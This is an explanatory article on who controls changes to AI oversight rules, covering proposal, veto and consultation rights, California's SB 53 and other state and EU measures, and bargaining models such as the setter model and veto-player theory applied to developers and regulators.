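# Who Controls Proposals to Change AI Oversight Rules

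## Who takes part in changing the rules, and what each may do

AI oversight rules govern how companies develop, test and release advanced AI systems. They most affect frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments write some of the rules, and the companies write others in published documents on how they assess and limit severe risks from their own models. Several parties usually take part in changing any of these rules: executives and company boards, legislators, regulators, outside experts, and the groups that lobby them.

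Whether a company controls changes to the rules that oversee it depends on more than who may propose them. The regulator can rewrite or reject a company's proposal, and a company with no right to propose changes can give a finished text to a legislator who has one. A company that likes the current rule can also do nothing, if nobody else can get a new one approved. Assessing a company's control therefore requires looking at the other roles in the procedure, the rule that applies when every proposal fails, and the kinds of influence that no procedure mentions.

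### Formal roles

In a hypothetical case, a developer must test each new model for dangerous capabilities for 20 days before release. The developer finds this slow and wants 5 days, while its regulator thinks about 30 would be right. The developer may submit a new number, and the regulator decides, but it must first hear from the outside auditor that checks the tests.

The developer holds the proposal right, the formal power to put a rule change forward for decision. Only the regulator holds the approval right, the formal power to turn a proposal into a rule, so it can also refuse a proposal. The auditor has a consultation right, which lets it be heard before a decision but not block it. For example, if the auditor explains that 5 days is too short to find the subtler problems, the regulator can still approve 5 days.

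If a added clause requires the auditor's signature for any reduction, the auditor gains a veto, which is the power to stop a change that others want but not to impose one. The auditor can keep the testing period from falling to 5 days but cannot raise it to 25, however good its evidence. When a procedure requires two approvals, each approver in effect has a veto over the other, so neither can make a rule alone.

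Carrying out a rule is a different job from changing it. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, which compares five US proposals for governing advanced AI by who should have primary oversight and who would receive tasks. One proposal, from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups, would give independent auditors full access to companies' data and systems, while Congress would write rules on how companies may use AI. Those auditors might know better than anyone how a rule works in practice but have no formal say over its wording.

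Every procedure also has a default, the rule that applies if nobody adopts a proposal. Usually this is the existing rule. It can also be a fallback rule fixed in advance, or no rule at all, as when a requirement expires unless someone renews it. The default matters because it determines what a refusal costs. Suppose the regulator always prefers the number closer to its own 30 days, and must take the developer's proposal or leave it:

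- If the 20-day rule stays in force by default, the regulator refuses 5 days, and no reduction can pass.
- If the requirement expires at the end of the year, refusal means no testing. Five days beats none, so the regulator approves 5.
- If a fallback of 40 days takes over, the regulator accepts 21 days, which is 9 away from what it wants where the fallback is 10 away. It refuses 19.

The parties, their rights and their wishes are the same each time, but the result is 20 days, 5 days or about 21. Real cases have fallback rules too. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. While experts were still drafting it, the European Commission announced that it would provide common rules itself if the code proved inadequate.

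The regulator in these three cases worked under a closed rule, which allows it only to accept or reject a proposal. Under an open rule it can amend the proposal first. (The terms come from the US House of Representatives, where a closed rule bars members from amending a bill on the floor.) With an open rule the regulator would change the 5 to 30 and approve that, whatever the default. The developer's right to propose would then be worth much less, but it would still have some value if nobody else may propose, because the developer could choose not to. In the case where the requirement expires, that would leave the developer with no testing duty.

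### Formal rights and informal influence

Formal rights, and changes to them, are easy to observe because they are written down in a statute, a company policy or the rules of a committee. One such right was dropped from California's main law on frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that an earlier version let the state's Attorney General issue regulations adjusting the definition of the developers that the law covers. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), instead has the Department of Technology review the definitions every year, with input from industry, academics and others, and send recommendations to the Legislature. The department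 can only advise, so the existing definitions stay unless the Legislature changes them.

Informal influence means affecting a rule's content without a formal right to do so. It can come through drafting, expertise, access or money. No procedure lists it, so an observer has to infer it by comparing successive drafts and the final wording with what outside parties asked for in their submissions. This is easier for SB 53 because the committee listed the cuts that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million a year, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three more associations opposed it unless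 it was amended, but none of the five had a vote.

Comparing drafts can't prove that a request caused a change, even when the new wording is closer to what was requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding predecessor, in 2024, and legislators may have trimmed SB 53 as much to avoid a second veto as to satisfy the business groups. The committee's stated reason reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it. Industry was also divided, since Anthropic supported SB 53.

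The outcome also varied from state to state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and company rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces a duty to use outside evaluators through several bills. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included the duty, but it met fierce opposition and was not in the text the governor signed. California legislators added it in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois lawmakers approved it as a firm obligation. Whatever influence the opponents had in New York and California, they did not block the duty in Illinois.

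Companies can also influence rules through their existing practices, which leaves no submission to compare with the law. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, which the law then made a duty. CSIS found the same pattern more widely, with the most demanding state bills failing and modest ones that mirrored what companies already did becoming law. Legislators used existing practice as a template, and the companies need not have asked them to. This counts as influence under the definition above, but it is poor evidence that anyone tried to steer the law.

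Companies publish some of the text they propose, but some becomes public only through leaks. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. In October 2026 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discussed a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress but that was not among the published submissions.

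### Three layers of rules

A frontier developer faces rules at three layers, and the formal roles fall to different parties at each.

The layer closest to the company is its own safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Insiders hold the main formal rights to change it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is an oversight body that can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Frameworks can change quickly. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from roughly the last three months of that period.

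Codes and technical standards form the middle layer. They are usually voluntary and spell out in detail how a company can meet a duty that a law states only in general terms. Standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and company engineers often sit on the committees that write them. The European code matters most to frontier developers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared it with many outside parties, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was adequate. A company can refuse to sign, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must then show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

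Statutes and the regulations that agencies make under them are at the top. An agency can do only what its statute allows. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services issue regulations that accept certain federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, but gives it no power to add to what a safety framework must contain. A federal law can in turn preempt, or displace, a state statute on the same matter. Several bills on frontier AI are before Congress, including one that LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in House committees since July 2026.

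The table gives one example of each layer, with statutes and regulations on separate lines.

| Layer | Proposal right | Approval right | Veto | Consultation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Anthropic) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors | Nobody besides the board, which can refuse | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Code of practice (EU) | Independent experts, who draft the text | Commission, with the AI Board, by finding the code adequate | No company; each can only decline to sign | AI companies and other interested parties |
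| Statute (California) | Members of the Legislature | Both houses, with the governor's signature | Either house; the governor, unless two-thirds of each house override | Companies and advocacy groups at hearings; Department of Technology on SB 53's definitions |
| Regulation under a statute | The agency that the statute names | The same agency | Courts, if the regulation goes beyond the statute | The public, including developers |

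A large frontier developer's power over its own framework, listed in the table, also lets it change what it must do to comply with state law. SB 53 requires the developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If it breaches the framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty in court of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer may change the framework through its own internal procedure. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and no state official has to approve it.

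The statute lists ten subjects that every framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer can rewrite its approach to each subject, but only legislators can remove one from the list. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the bargain behind this design, in which companies choose the practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Under such laws, a developer has considerable control over what its framework contains but very little formal control over whether it must have one.

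### Four views of who decides

Parties have informal influence as well as formal roles, so people can disagree about which party determines the outcome. On one view, it is the party with the right to propose, because it picks the alternative that everyone else must weigh against the default. On a second, it is the parties that can block a change, since the change survives only if each of them accepts it. On a third, the parties that matter settle the content in a pre-agreement before the formal proposal or vote, which the later steps mostly ratify. On a fourth, it is whoever supplies the text and the expertise, because the people with formal rights end up choosing among options that they did not write and cannot easily check.

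## The view that the party with the right to propose decides

Supporters of this view accept that a proposer cannot pass a rule alone. But a proposer who knows what the approver will tolerate can propose the rule that most favours the proposer among those the approver would still prefer to the default.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, by the economists Romer and Rosenthal (1978), introduced the standard model of this argument. In the model, a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a budget fixed by law applies. Romer and Rosenthal called the party with the sole right to make proposals the "agenda setter," so economists call their theory the setter model.

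### A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

The model can be drawn on a line from 0, meaning no requirement, to 10, the strictest rule anyone considers. Each party has an ideal point and prefers rules closer to it. If the regulator's ideal is *a* and the default is *q*, the regulator accepts a proposal *x* whenever *x* is at least as close to *a* as *q* is, or |*x* − *a*| ≤ |*q* − *a*|. (By convention, it accepts ties.) The acceptable rules therefore form a range centered on *a*, with *q* at one end. The developer, which alone may propose, picks the point in that range that it likes best.

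Suppose a developer's ideal rule is 3 and a regulator's is 6. If the default is 8, which is 2 points from the regulator's ideal, the regulator accepts anything from 4 to 8, so the developer proposes 4. If the default is 6, the regulator already has its ideal and refuses every change. If the default is 0, the regulator would accept any rule on the scale, because none is further from 6 than 0 is, so the developer gets 3.

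| Default | Rules the regulator accepts | Result under a closed rule | Result under an open rule, if the developer proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 only | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 3 | 6 |

When the default is 8, the developer gets the whole gain. The outcome moves from 5 points away from the developer's ideal to 1 point away, but is still 2 points from the regulator's. A stricter default doesn't help the regulator. If a legislator sets the default at 10 to strengthen the regulator's position, the developer gets its ideal of 3, because the regulator prefers 3 to 10.

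That last result depends on the regulator disliking excess strictness as much as laxity. If each point below 6 bothered it twice as much as each point above 6, it would reject any proposal under 5 when the default is 8, and any proposal under 4 when the default is 10. The developer would still gain from proposing, but less.

Romer and Rosenthal found the same dependence on the default in public spending. When the fallback budget is at or above what the median voter wants, the setter can gain nothing. Below that point, a lower fallback leads to a higher approved budget. Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one, but in their model voters approve a more expensive bridge when the old one is in worse condition.

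They also warned about laws under which programmes lapse unless the legislature renews them. Critics of wasteful spending favoured such laws in the 1970s. But if most legislators can't accept a budget of zero, an agency that controls the proposal can use the threat of a lapse to get a larger budget. The developer in the earlier testing example gained from an expiring requirement in the same way.

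Oregon later provided a test. Its school districts needed voters' consent to spend more than a legal base tied to their 1916 spending, and in many districts that base was zero. Romer and Rosenthal had predicted higher budgets where the base was low. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, studied what happened when the state changed the fallback. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its proposal could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. This safety net sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback, even though the districts kept the sole right to propose. The evidence therefore supports the model but counts against the simplest form of the view.

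In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". To predict an outcome, an analyst has to specify what the setter and the voters want, the rules of the procedure, whether voters look ahead, and what each party knows. The original version has one vote, one setter and no uncertainty.

Some governments hold a near-monopoly on proposals. Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, list several cases. Under the US fast-track procedure, the president submits a treaty that Congress can accept or reject but not amend. In some policy areas only the European Commission may propose EU legislation, and the procedure can make its text hard to amend. Many parliamentary governments can attach a confidence vote to a bill. Italy's prime minister did so in 1995, after members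 of the lower house had proposed more than 150 amendments to the budget, and the budget passed without them. The proposer in each of these cases is a public body, whereas a company that wants a new statute usually has to persuade someone else to propose it.

### Amendments and the power to stay silent

Under an open rule, the regulator amends any proposal to its own ideal, so the last column of the table is constant. With a default of 8, the developer still gains by proposing, since 6 is closer to its ideal than 8, but it gains 2 points less than under the closed rule.

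If the default is 4, the developer does better to propose nothing, because any proposal would end at 6 and it prefers 4. If nobody else may propose, the default stays at 4, even though the regulator has full power to amend and approve proposals. Political scientists call this gatekeeping. In the example, the developer benefits from keeping the matter off the agenda whenever the default lies between 0 and 6. Gatekeeping can only preserve the default, so it is most useful to a party that is already satisfied with it.

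Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, used his control over proposals against individual members. According to Dahm and Glazer, he reportedly punished disloyal members by refusing to schedule bills they favoured, which left them no chance to vote on those bills, and by not recognising them when they wanted to offer amendments. He also limited amendments on the floor while chairing the committee that set the terms of debate.

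A company can be a gatekeeper only where outsiders can't propose changes. Its managers may be able to keep an amendment to its own safety framework from being considered, but they can't stop a California legislator from introducing a bill.

### Rival proposers

Adding another proposer to the example changes the result even under a closed rule. Suppose a public safety institute with an ideal of 7 may also submit a rule, and the regulator can choose between the two submissions and the default of 8. The developer's 4 now loses to the institute's 7, which is only 1 point from the regulator's ideal of 6. To win, the developer must offer a closer rule, such as 5.5, but the institute can then answer with 6.4, so competition moves both proposals towards 6.

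Romer and Rosenthal left open whether this kind of competition would remove all of the setter's power. When policy varies along a single scale, there is a fairly clear answer, which Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, credit to a 1996 model by David Baron. In that model, different legislators propose over time, and each rule that passes becomes the default for the next round. In the long run, the policy settles at the point the median legislator prefers.

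Competition is weaker when the parties are dividing something, because there is no middle position for offers to converge on. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled a group of *n* members who split a fixed sum by majority vote. A random draw gives each member an equal chance to propose a split, and the others vote on it under a closed rule. If it fails, the draw and vote repeat until a split passes.

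The proposer's share follows from what the others expect if they refuse. All members are in the same position before a draw, so each expects 1/*n* on average. Waiting a round reduces the value of that to *d*/*n*, where the discount factor *d* is 1 for members who don't mind waiting and lower for impatient ones. A member will therefore accept *d*/*n* now. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides its own, buys exactly that many at this price and gives the other members nothing. As Baron and Ferejohn found, it keeps

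1 − *d*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

With five patient members, the proposer keeps 60%, two partners get 20% each, and the other two members get nothing. If waiting halves the value of a share, the partners accept 10% each and the proposer keeps 80%. In larger groups of patient members, the proposer's share falls towards half, but it grows relative to an equal share, from three times as much among five members to 51 times as much among 101.

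So the right to propose is valuable even to someone who holds it by luck and may lose it in the next round, but how valuable is less certain. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, had people play the game in a laboratory. Proposers did much less well than predicted, because their partners refused the small shares that they should accept under the theory. Diermeier and Fong report that Brian Knight, in a 2005 study of transport projects that members of Congress had earmarked for particular districts, confirmed that proposal power was valuable but found it considerably more constrained than in the model.

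*Models of Elections* (Squintani) notes that allowing amendments reduces the proposer's advantage in this setting too. But such an open rule may reduce it less than economists had thought. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) reworks the open-rule half of Baron and Ferejohn's theory and finds that agreement tends to take longer, and the split tends to be less equal, than they had predicted.

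Few disputes about AI oversight involve dividing a fixed sum. The model fits best when parties divide costs or exemptions, such as when several companies decide who pays for a shared testing facility. When parties disagree only about how strict a single requirement should be, Baron's result about the median fits better.

### Proposing again after each vote

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) make the most ambitious claim for proposal power. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, they prove that, under certain conditions, an agenda setter who can keep making proposals gets its favourite policy whatever the starting point, even though every change needs a majority and the voters foresee what will follow.

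Their procedure has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the setter proposes a policy, and the voters choose by majority between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the last round's winner takes effect. The setter makes no promises about later proposals and can adapt each one to what has just passed.

One of their examples has four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The setter likes *w* best and *z*, the initial default, least. Three voters rank the policies as follows.

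| Party | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Setter (no vote) | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y*, *z*, *w*, *x* |

The majority's preferences form a cycle. Two of the three voters prefer *y* to *z*, two prefer *x* to *y*, and two prefer *w* to *x*, but all three prefer *z* to *w*. Starting from *z*, the setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w* over three rounds. All three proposals pass, and the voters end up with *w*, which each of them likes less than *z*.

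The voters are not being naive. Working backwards shows why they agree:

- In the last round the setter proposes its favourite among the policies that can beat the default. That is *w* if the default is *x*, *x* if it is *y*, and *y* if it is *z*.
- In the second round, with *y* as the default, accepting *x* leads to *w*, while rejecting it leads to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept.
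- In the first round, accepting *y* leads to *w*. Rejecting it leaves *z* in place with two rounds to go, and the same reasoning shows that *z* would then give way to *x*. The real choice is again between *w* and *x*, and voters 1 and 3 again vote yes.

Voters 1 and 3 would both rather keep *z*, but they can't count on each other to vote for it. In a final vote between *z* and *y*, voter 3 would join voter 2 in choosing *y*.

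This result depends on a condition called *manipulability*. A set of choices is manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Each extra round then lets the setter move to a policy it likes better, until it reaches its favourite. With a finite list of policies, this takes at most one round fewer than the number of policies. Ali and colleagues also proved that if the condition fails, the setter can't reach its favourite from some starting points.

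The condition fails on a single scale, unless the setter and the median voter want the same thing. When a policy lies between their ideals, no change can benefit both the setter and a majority, because any move towards one ideal is a move away from the other. In the earlier example, a developer that has brought the rule down to 4 can't get it to 3 by proposing again.

With three or more separate issues, manipulability almost always holds, so a setter gains by bundling issues. For example, adding incident reporting and penalties to a bill that deals only with the length of testing gives the setter new ways to assemble a majority, even if it is already happy with the default on those two issues. The setter can also use money. If it can attach payments or local projects to a policy, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. It doesn't matter whether the legislature uses an open or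 a closed rule, because the setter makes all the proposals in either case.

But the result holds only if no single member's consent is essential. A lone regulator, or any other party whose agreement every change requires, can refuse every proposal and keep the default, so no sequence of offers can leave it worse off than it began. The theorem therefore gives reason to worry about majority votes in legislatures and committees, but much less reason to worry about a company asking one agency to relax a rule.

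Dahm and Glazer describe a different advantage of staying in charge, the ability to punish people for how they voted. In their illustration, the setter asks 100 legislators to pay $10,000 each for a project that benefits only the setter. A later proposal will tax everyone another $10,000 but pay $10,001 to 51 of them, and the setter makes clear that anyone who opposes the first project will not be among the 51. If the others vote yes, a legislator who votes no doesn't change the result and is sure to lose the second $10,000. Voting yes gives a legislator a 51% chance of the payment, which cuts the expected loss from the second proposal to about $4,900. Everyone voting yes is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their vote alone, even though the first project benefits none of them. A committee chair may have this kind of power over colleagues, but the right to propose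 doesn't give a developer similar power over its regulator.

### Reconsideration without a deadline

The setter in the three-round example has the last word because no one can reopen the matter after the final vote, but many rules have no final vote. In a later version of their paper, Diermeier and Fong (2010) showed that a sole proposer who can reopen a decision indefinitely may do worse than one who can propose only once.

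In one example, three players divide 10 units, and the first player makes all the proposals. The default gives them 3, 3 and 4. If there is only one vote, the first player proposes 7, 3 and 0. The second player loses nothing and votes yes, and the two outvote the third.

If the first player can propose again, the second player has reason to refuse 7, 3 and 0. Once that division is the default, the third player has nothing left to lose and would not oppose a further proposal of 10, 0 and 0. The second player would then be outvoted and lose everything. The second player therefore insists that the third keep at least 3 units, because a third player with something to lose won't vote to take the second player's share. The result is 4, 3 and 3. Diermeier and Fong write that "more formal power is less valuable power", since the proposer keeps 4 units instead of 7 because it can't commit to making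 no further proposals.

Ali and colleagues accept the point and attribute the disagreement to the deadline. If their four-policy example has no last round, the setter gets only *y*. Voters know that *x* would not last, because the setter would replace it with *w*. Voters 2 and 3 prefer *y* to *w*, so once *y* is in place they refuse to move to *x*. More generally, Ali and colleagues found that a setter does at least as well with several rounds and a known end as with one round, and at least as well with one round as with no end. A setter may therefore want to create a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or tying its proposal to a decision that can't wait, such as raising the government's debt limit.

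Which case applies to an AI rule depends on whether the rule is in legislation or a company's own policy. A bill that must pass before a legislative session ends has a deadline, though its supporters can usually try again the next year. A company's safety framework has no such deadline, and Anthropic's went through eight versions in under three years. Board members who expect more amendments have the same reason as Diermeier and Fong's second player to protect safeguards that matter mainly to a colleague. With one regulator and one scale, reconsideration makes no difference, because the developer has nobody else to bargain with.

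### Uncertainty on both sides

In all of these models, the proposer knows exactly what the others will accept, which lets it take the whole gain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers the case where the default is 0 and the proposer always wants a higher number. If the proposer knows the approver's ideal number, it offers exactly twice that, which the approver likes no better than the default.

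An approver can do better if its wishes are private. In the earlier example, the developer's ideal is 3 and the default is 8. Suppose the developer isn't sure whether the regulator's ideal is 6 or 7. A regulator that wants 7 accepts nothing below 6. If the developer proposes 4, it risks a refusal that leaves it with 8, while a proposal of 6 is sure to pass. If it thinks 7 is the likelier ideal and wants to end up as close to 3 as it can on average, it proposes 6. A regulator that wants 6 then gets its ideal under a closed rule, but only because the developer thought it was probably stricter.

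*Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) reaches a similar result for a group that votes repeatedly on one setter's offers. If everyone knows how much a change is worth, the setter leaves the decisive voter no better off than under the default. If only the voters know, the decisive voter usually keeps part of the gain when the change is worth a lot, although under some conditions the setter still gets nearly all of it. A regulator therefore has a reason not to tell a developer the weakest rule it would accept.

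The approver may also be unsure about the proposal, which is common when a developer knows its own models far better than its regulator does. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) show in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* that this advantage can hurt the developer. In their model, the proposer privately sees a set of workable policies and picks one. An approver who can't evaluate that policy still knows that the proposer chose it, and must consider why.

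In their example, each policy gives the proposer some amount *x* and the approver 2 − *x*, compared with a default that gives both 0. The values of *x* are random with an average of 1, so a policy picked at random would benefit the approver on average, and about 86% of policies benefit both sides. But if the approver can never check, the proposer will always choose the policy with the highest *x*. With *K* policies, the highest *x* averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*. For three policies that is about 1.83, which leaves the approver about 0.17, so it approves. Adding a fourth raises the average to about 2.08, so the approver expects to lose and refuses everything.

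The outcome is hardly better if the approver can sometimes check. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the approver understands the proposal, the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time, yet only 34% of proposals pass. The proposer's average gain is 0.58. It would be 1.47 if the proposer could commit to offering only policies that benefit both sides, and 0.90 if it let the policy be chosen at random. Ali, Mihm and Siga suggest that this is why lobby groups put so much effort into educating regulators, even though a better-informed regulator is more likely to notice a self-serving proposal.

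In this model, the approver is protected by its ability to refuse because the default is tolerable. A regulator whose only alternative is no rule at all has more to lose by acting on suspicion, since almost anything the developer might have picked would be an improvement.

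## The view that the parties who can block decide

Some people think that the parties who can block a proposal decide the outcome, because a new rule needs the consent of everyone who can stop it. The proposer therefore writes largely what it guesses those parties will tolerate. A regulator that can accept what happens if no proposal passes can refuse any proposal it distrusts. Refusing also takes less effort than proposing. A company that dislikes a bill needs neither a majority nor a text of its own if one person whose consent the bill requires rejects it.

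### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, gave the view its standard form. He defined a veto player as any person or group that must agree before a policy can change, such as a president, a legislative chamber or a party in a coalition government. To compare countries with different constitutions, he looked at the set of policies that every veto player would accept in place of the existing one. When this set is small, change is less likely, and any change that passes is modest.

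The strictness scale from the previous section shows how the set of possible changes shrinks. With a default of 8, a regulator whose ideal is 6 accepts anything from 4 to 8, so a developer that wants 3 proposes 4. Suppose the law also requires the consent of an auditor whose ideal is 7. The auditor accepts only 6 to 8, so the developer can get no lower than 6. If the auditor's ideal were 9, it would accept nothing below 8, and the rule could not change. Tsebelis proved in general that the set never grows when a veto player is added or when one moves further from the others along the same line.

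Counting veto players can mislead, however. An auditor with an ideal of 5 would accept everything from 2 to 8, which includes every rule the regulator accepts, so the auditor's veto would change nothing. Wikisum's *Tsebelis veto players*, a set of student notes on Tsebelis's later book, describes such a player as "absorbed" by another. Tsebelis also found that a committee deciding by majority leaves more room for change when its members disagree, because different majorities can form behind different proposals.

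Tsebelis took no position on whether stability is good, since that depends on whether one likes the existing policy. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the predominant view that countries with more veto players can commit to a policy more firmly but adapt it less easily. The same trade-off applies to AI oversight. If a company can't weaken a testing rule without three other parties' consent, a regulator probably can't tighten it quickly when models improve.

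### Vetoes that nobody uses

A veto can shape a rule even if its holder never uses it, because a proposer who expects a refusal will change the proposal first. Political scientists call this anticipated reactions. *Veto Power and Legislation* (McCarty and Poole, 1995) quotes a 1932 description of the US president's veto as an "ever-present, if unuttered, threat". It also reports that presidents issued 1,448 regular vetoes from 1789 to 1992, and that Congress overrode 104 of them, or 7%. Those figures don't count the bills that legislators changed in advance to avoid a veto.

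*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) considers the extreme case in which everyone knows what everyone else wants. Nobody then passes a bill that will fail, so vetoes never occur. The veto still moves policy towards its holder, so we cannot infer how much power it gives from the number of vetoes.

This view is hard to test because a veto that deters proposals can go unused, and so can a worthless one. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what the proposer wanted before it worried about a refusal, and proposers have little reason to publish that.

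The setter model can at least show when an unused veto should matter. Suppose only the regulator, whose ideal is 6, can now propose a rule, and the developer, whose ideal is 3, can only accept or veto it. Without the veto, the regulator would set the rule at 6 whatever the default. The last column of the table gives the result when the roles are reversed.

| Default | Rules the developer accepts | Result if the regulator proposes and the developer can veto | Result if the developer proposes and the regulator can veto |
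|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 only | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 6 | 3 |

With a default of 2, the veto lowers the rule from 6 to 4. In general, when the default *q* is below the veto holder's ideal *p*, a proposer whose ideal *c* is above *p* gets the smaller of *c* and 2*p* − *q*, which is 4 here.

If the default is 8, the developer's veto gives it no influence. Refusing would leave it with 8, which it likes even less than 6, so the regulator can ignore any threat to refuse. The veto also gives it no influence if the default is 0, meaning no rule at all, because 0 is as far from the developer's ideal as 6 is and the developer would gain nothing by refusing.

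A veto is most useful when the current rule lies between the rules the two sides prefer. Any change would then hurt one side, and the developer gets as much from a veto as it would from the right to propose. A company content with the current rule therefore loses little by being unable to propose changes, as long as it can block them.

Even when a veto works, it may only prevent a worse outcome. If the default is 2, the developer ends up with 4, which is exactly as far from its ideal as the default was, so the regulator gets the whole gain. McCarty and Poole conclude from the same logic that the veto by itself gives a president little influence over legislation.

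Studies of the US budget support the point about defaults. Cameron and McCarty report that a 1988 study of spending bills by Kiewiet and McCubbins found that the veto gives a president strong power to cut budgets but much less to raise them. A president who wants more money than Congress offers gains little by vetoing the bill, because the default that would then apply is usually even lower.

The possibility of an override weakens a veto further. Suppose the default is 2 and legislators can override the developer's veto if a decisive member, whose ideal is 3.5, agrees. That member accepts anything up to 5, so the regulator can get 5 instead of 4 even if the developer objects.

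### Why vetoes happen at all

If proposers always foresaw a refusal, there would be no vetoes to count. Cameron and McCarty review several reasons why they happen anyway.

The simplest explanation for a veto is that the proposer is unsure of the veto holder's ideal and asks for too much. With the default still at 2 and the regulator still proposing, the regulator might not know whether the developer's ideal is 3 or 4.5. A proposal of 4 is sure to pass but leaves the regulator 2 points from its ideal. A proposal of 6 passes only if the developer's ideal is 4.5, and a veto leaves the regulator 4 points away. The regulator will therefore propose 6 whenever it thinks an ideal of 3 is less than 50% likely, and sometimes the developer will veto it. Vetoes are more likely when the two sides' ideals are further apart.

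A developer with an ideal of 4.5 may also veto a rule at 6, even though it prefers 6 to the default of 2. If the veto convinced the regulator that the developer's ideal was 3, the regulator would return with an offer of 4, half a point from the developer's true ideal. The developer does better on average by vetoing 6 as long as the chance that the regulator gives up after a veto is below 50%. Cameron and McCarty call these strategic vetoes. They should become rarer near the end of a legislative session, when the veto holder has no later offer to influence.

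Threats raise a similar problem, because making one carries no penalty and every veto holder would like to seem hard to please. In a 1989 model by Steven Matthews, the proposer can infer from a threat only that the holder is probably not one who would accept any proposal. Some holders bluff, but the proposer still concedes more after a threat. Cameron and McCarty report that studies of US presidents from Truman to Clinton strongly support the model.

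Legislators may also want the executive to veto a bill. In what Cameron and McCarty call the blame game, they send a bill they know the executive will refuse, to persuade voters that the executive holds extreme views. This works best when voters still think the executive is moderate, and it should be more common in election years. Groseclose and McCarty found in 2000 that presidents' approval ratings fell after vetoes, as the model predicts. John Gilmour found in 2001 that newspapers had predicted most vetoes in advance, which is hard to explain if proposers are simply misinformed.

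The uncertainty models predict that when legislators try again after a veto, their new bill will contain concessions. Cameron's study of vetoes since the Second World War found very substantial support for this. The models also predict smaller concessions in important bills than in minor ones, because an important bill is likely to come back after a veto, so its supporters can bargain harder.

### Proposal rights and veto rights together

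In the examples so far, one party proposes and another can veto. McCarty's *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining* (2000) presents a more general model in which any member of a group may have some chance of proposing and some power to block. He found that the two rights interact, so studying one without the other may lead to mistaken conclusions about its effect.

The members in his model divide a sum of money. According to Wikisum's *McCarty*, another set of student notes, the strength of a member's veto depends on how many votes it takes to override it. A strong veto usually raises the share its holder demands, but a proposer who needs only some of the members can leave out those who demand the most. Suppose a proposer needs two more votes from four colleagues. Two would settle for 15% of the money each, while the other two hold out for 30% each because their vetoes give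 them better prospects in the next round. The proposer picks the first two, and the two members with stronger vetoes get nothing.

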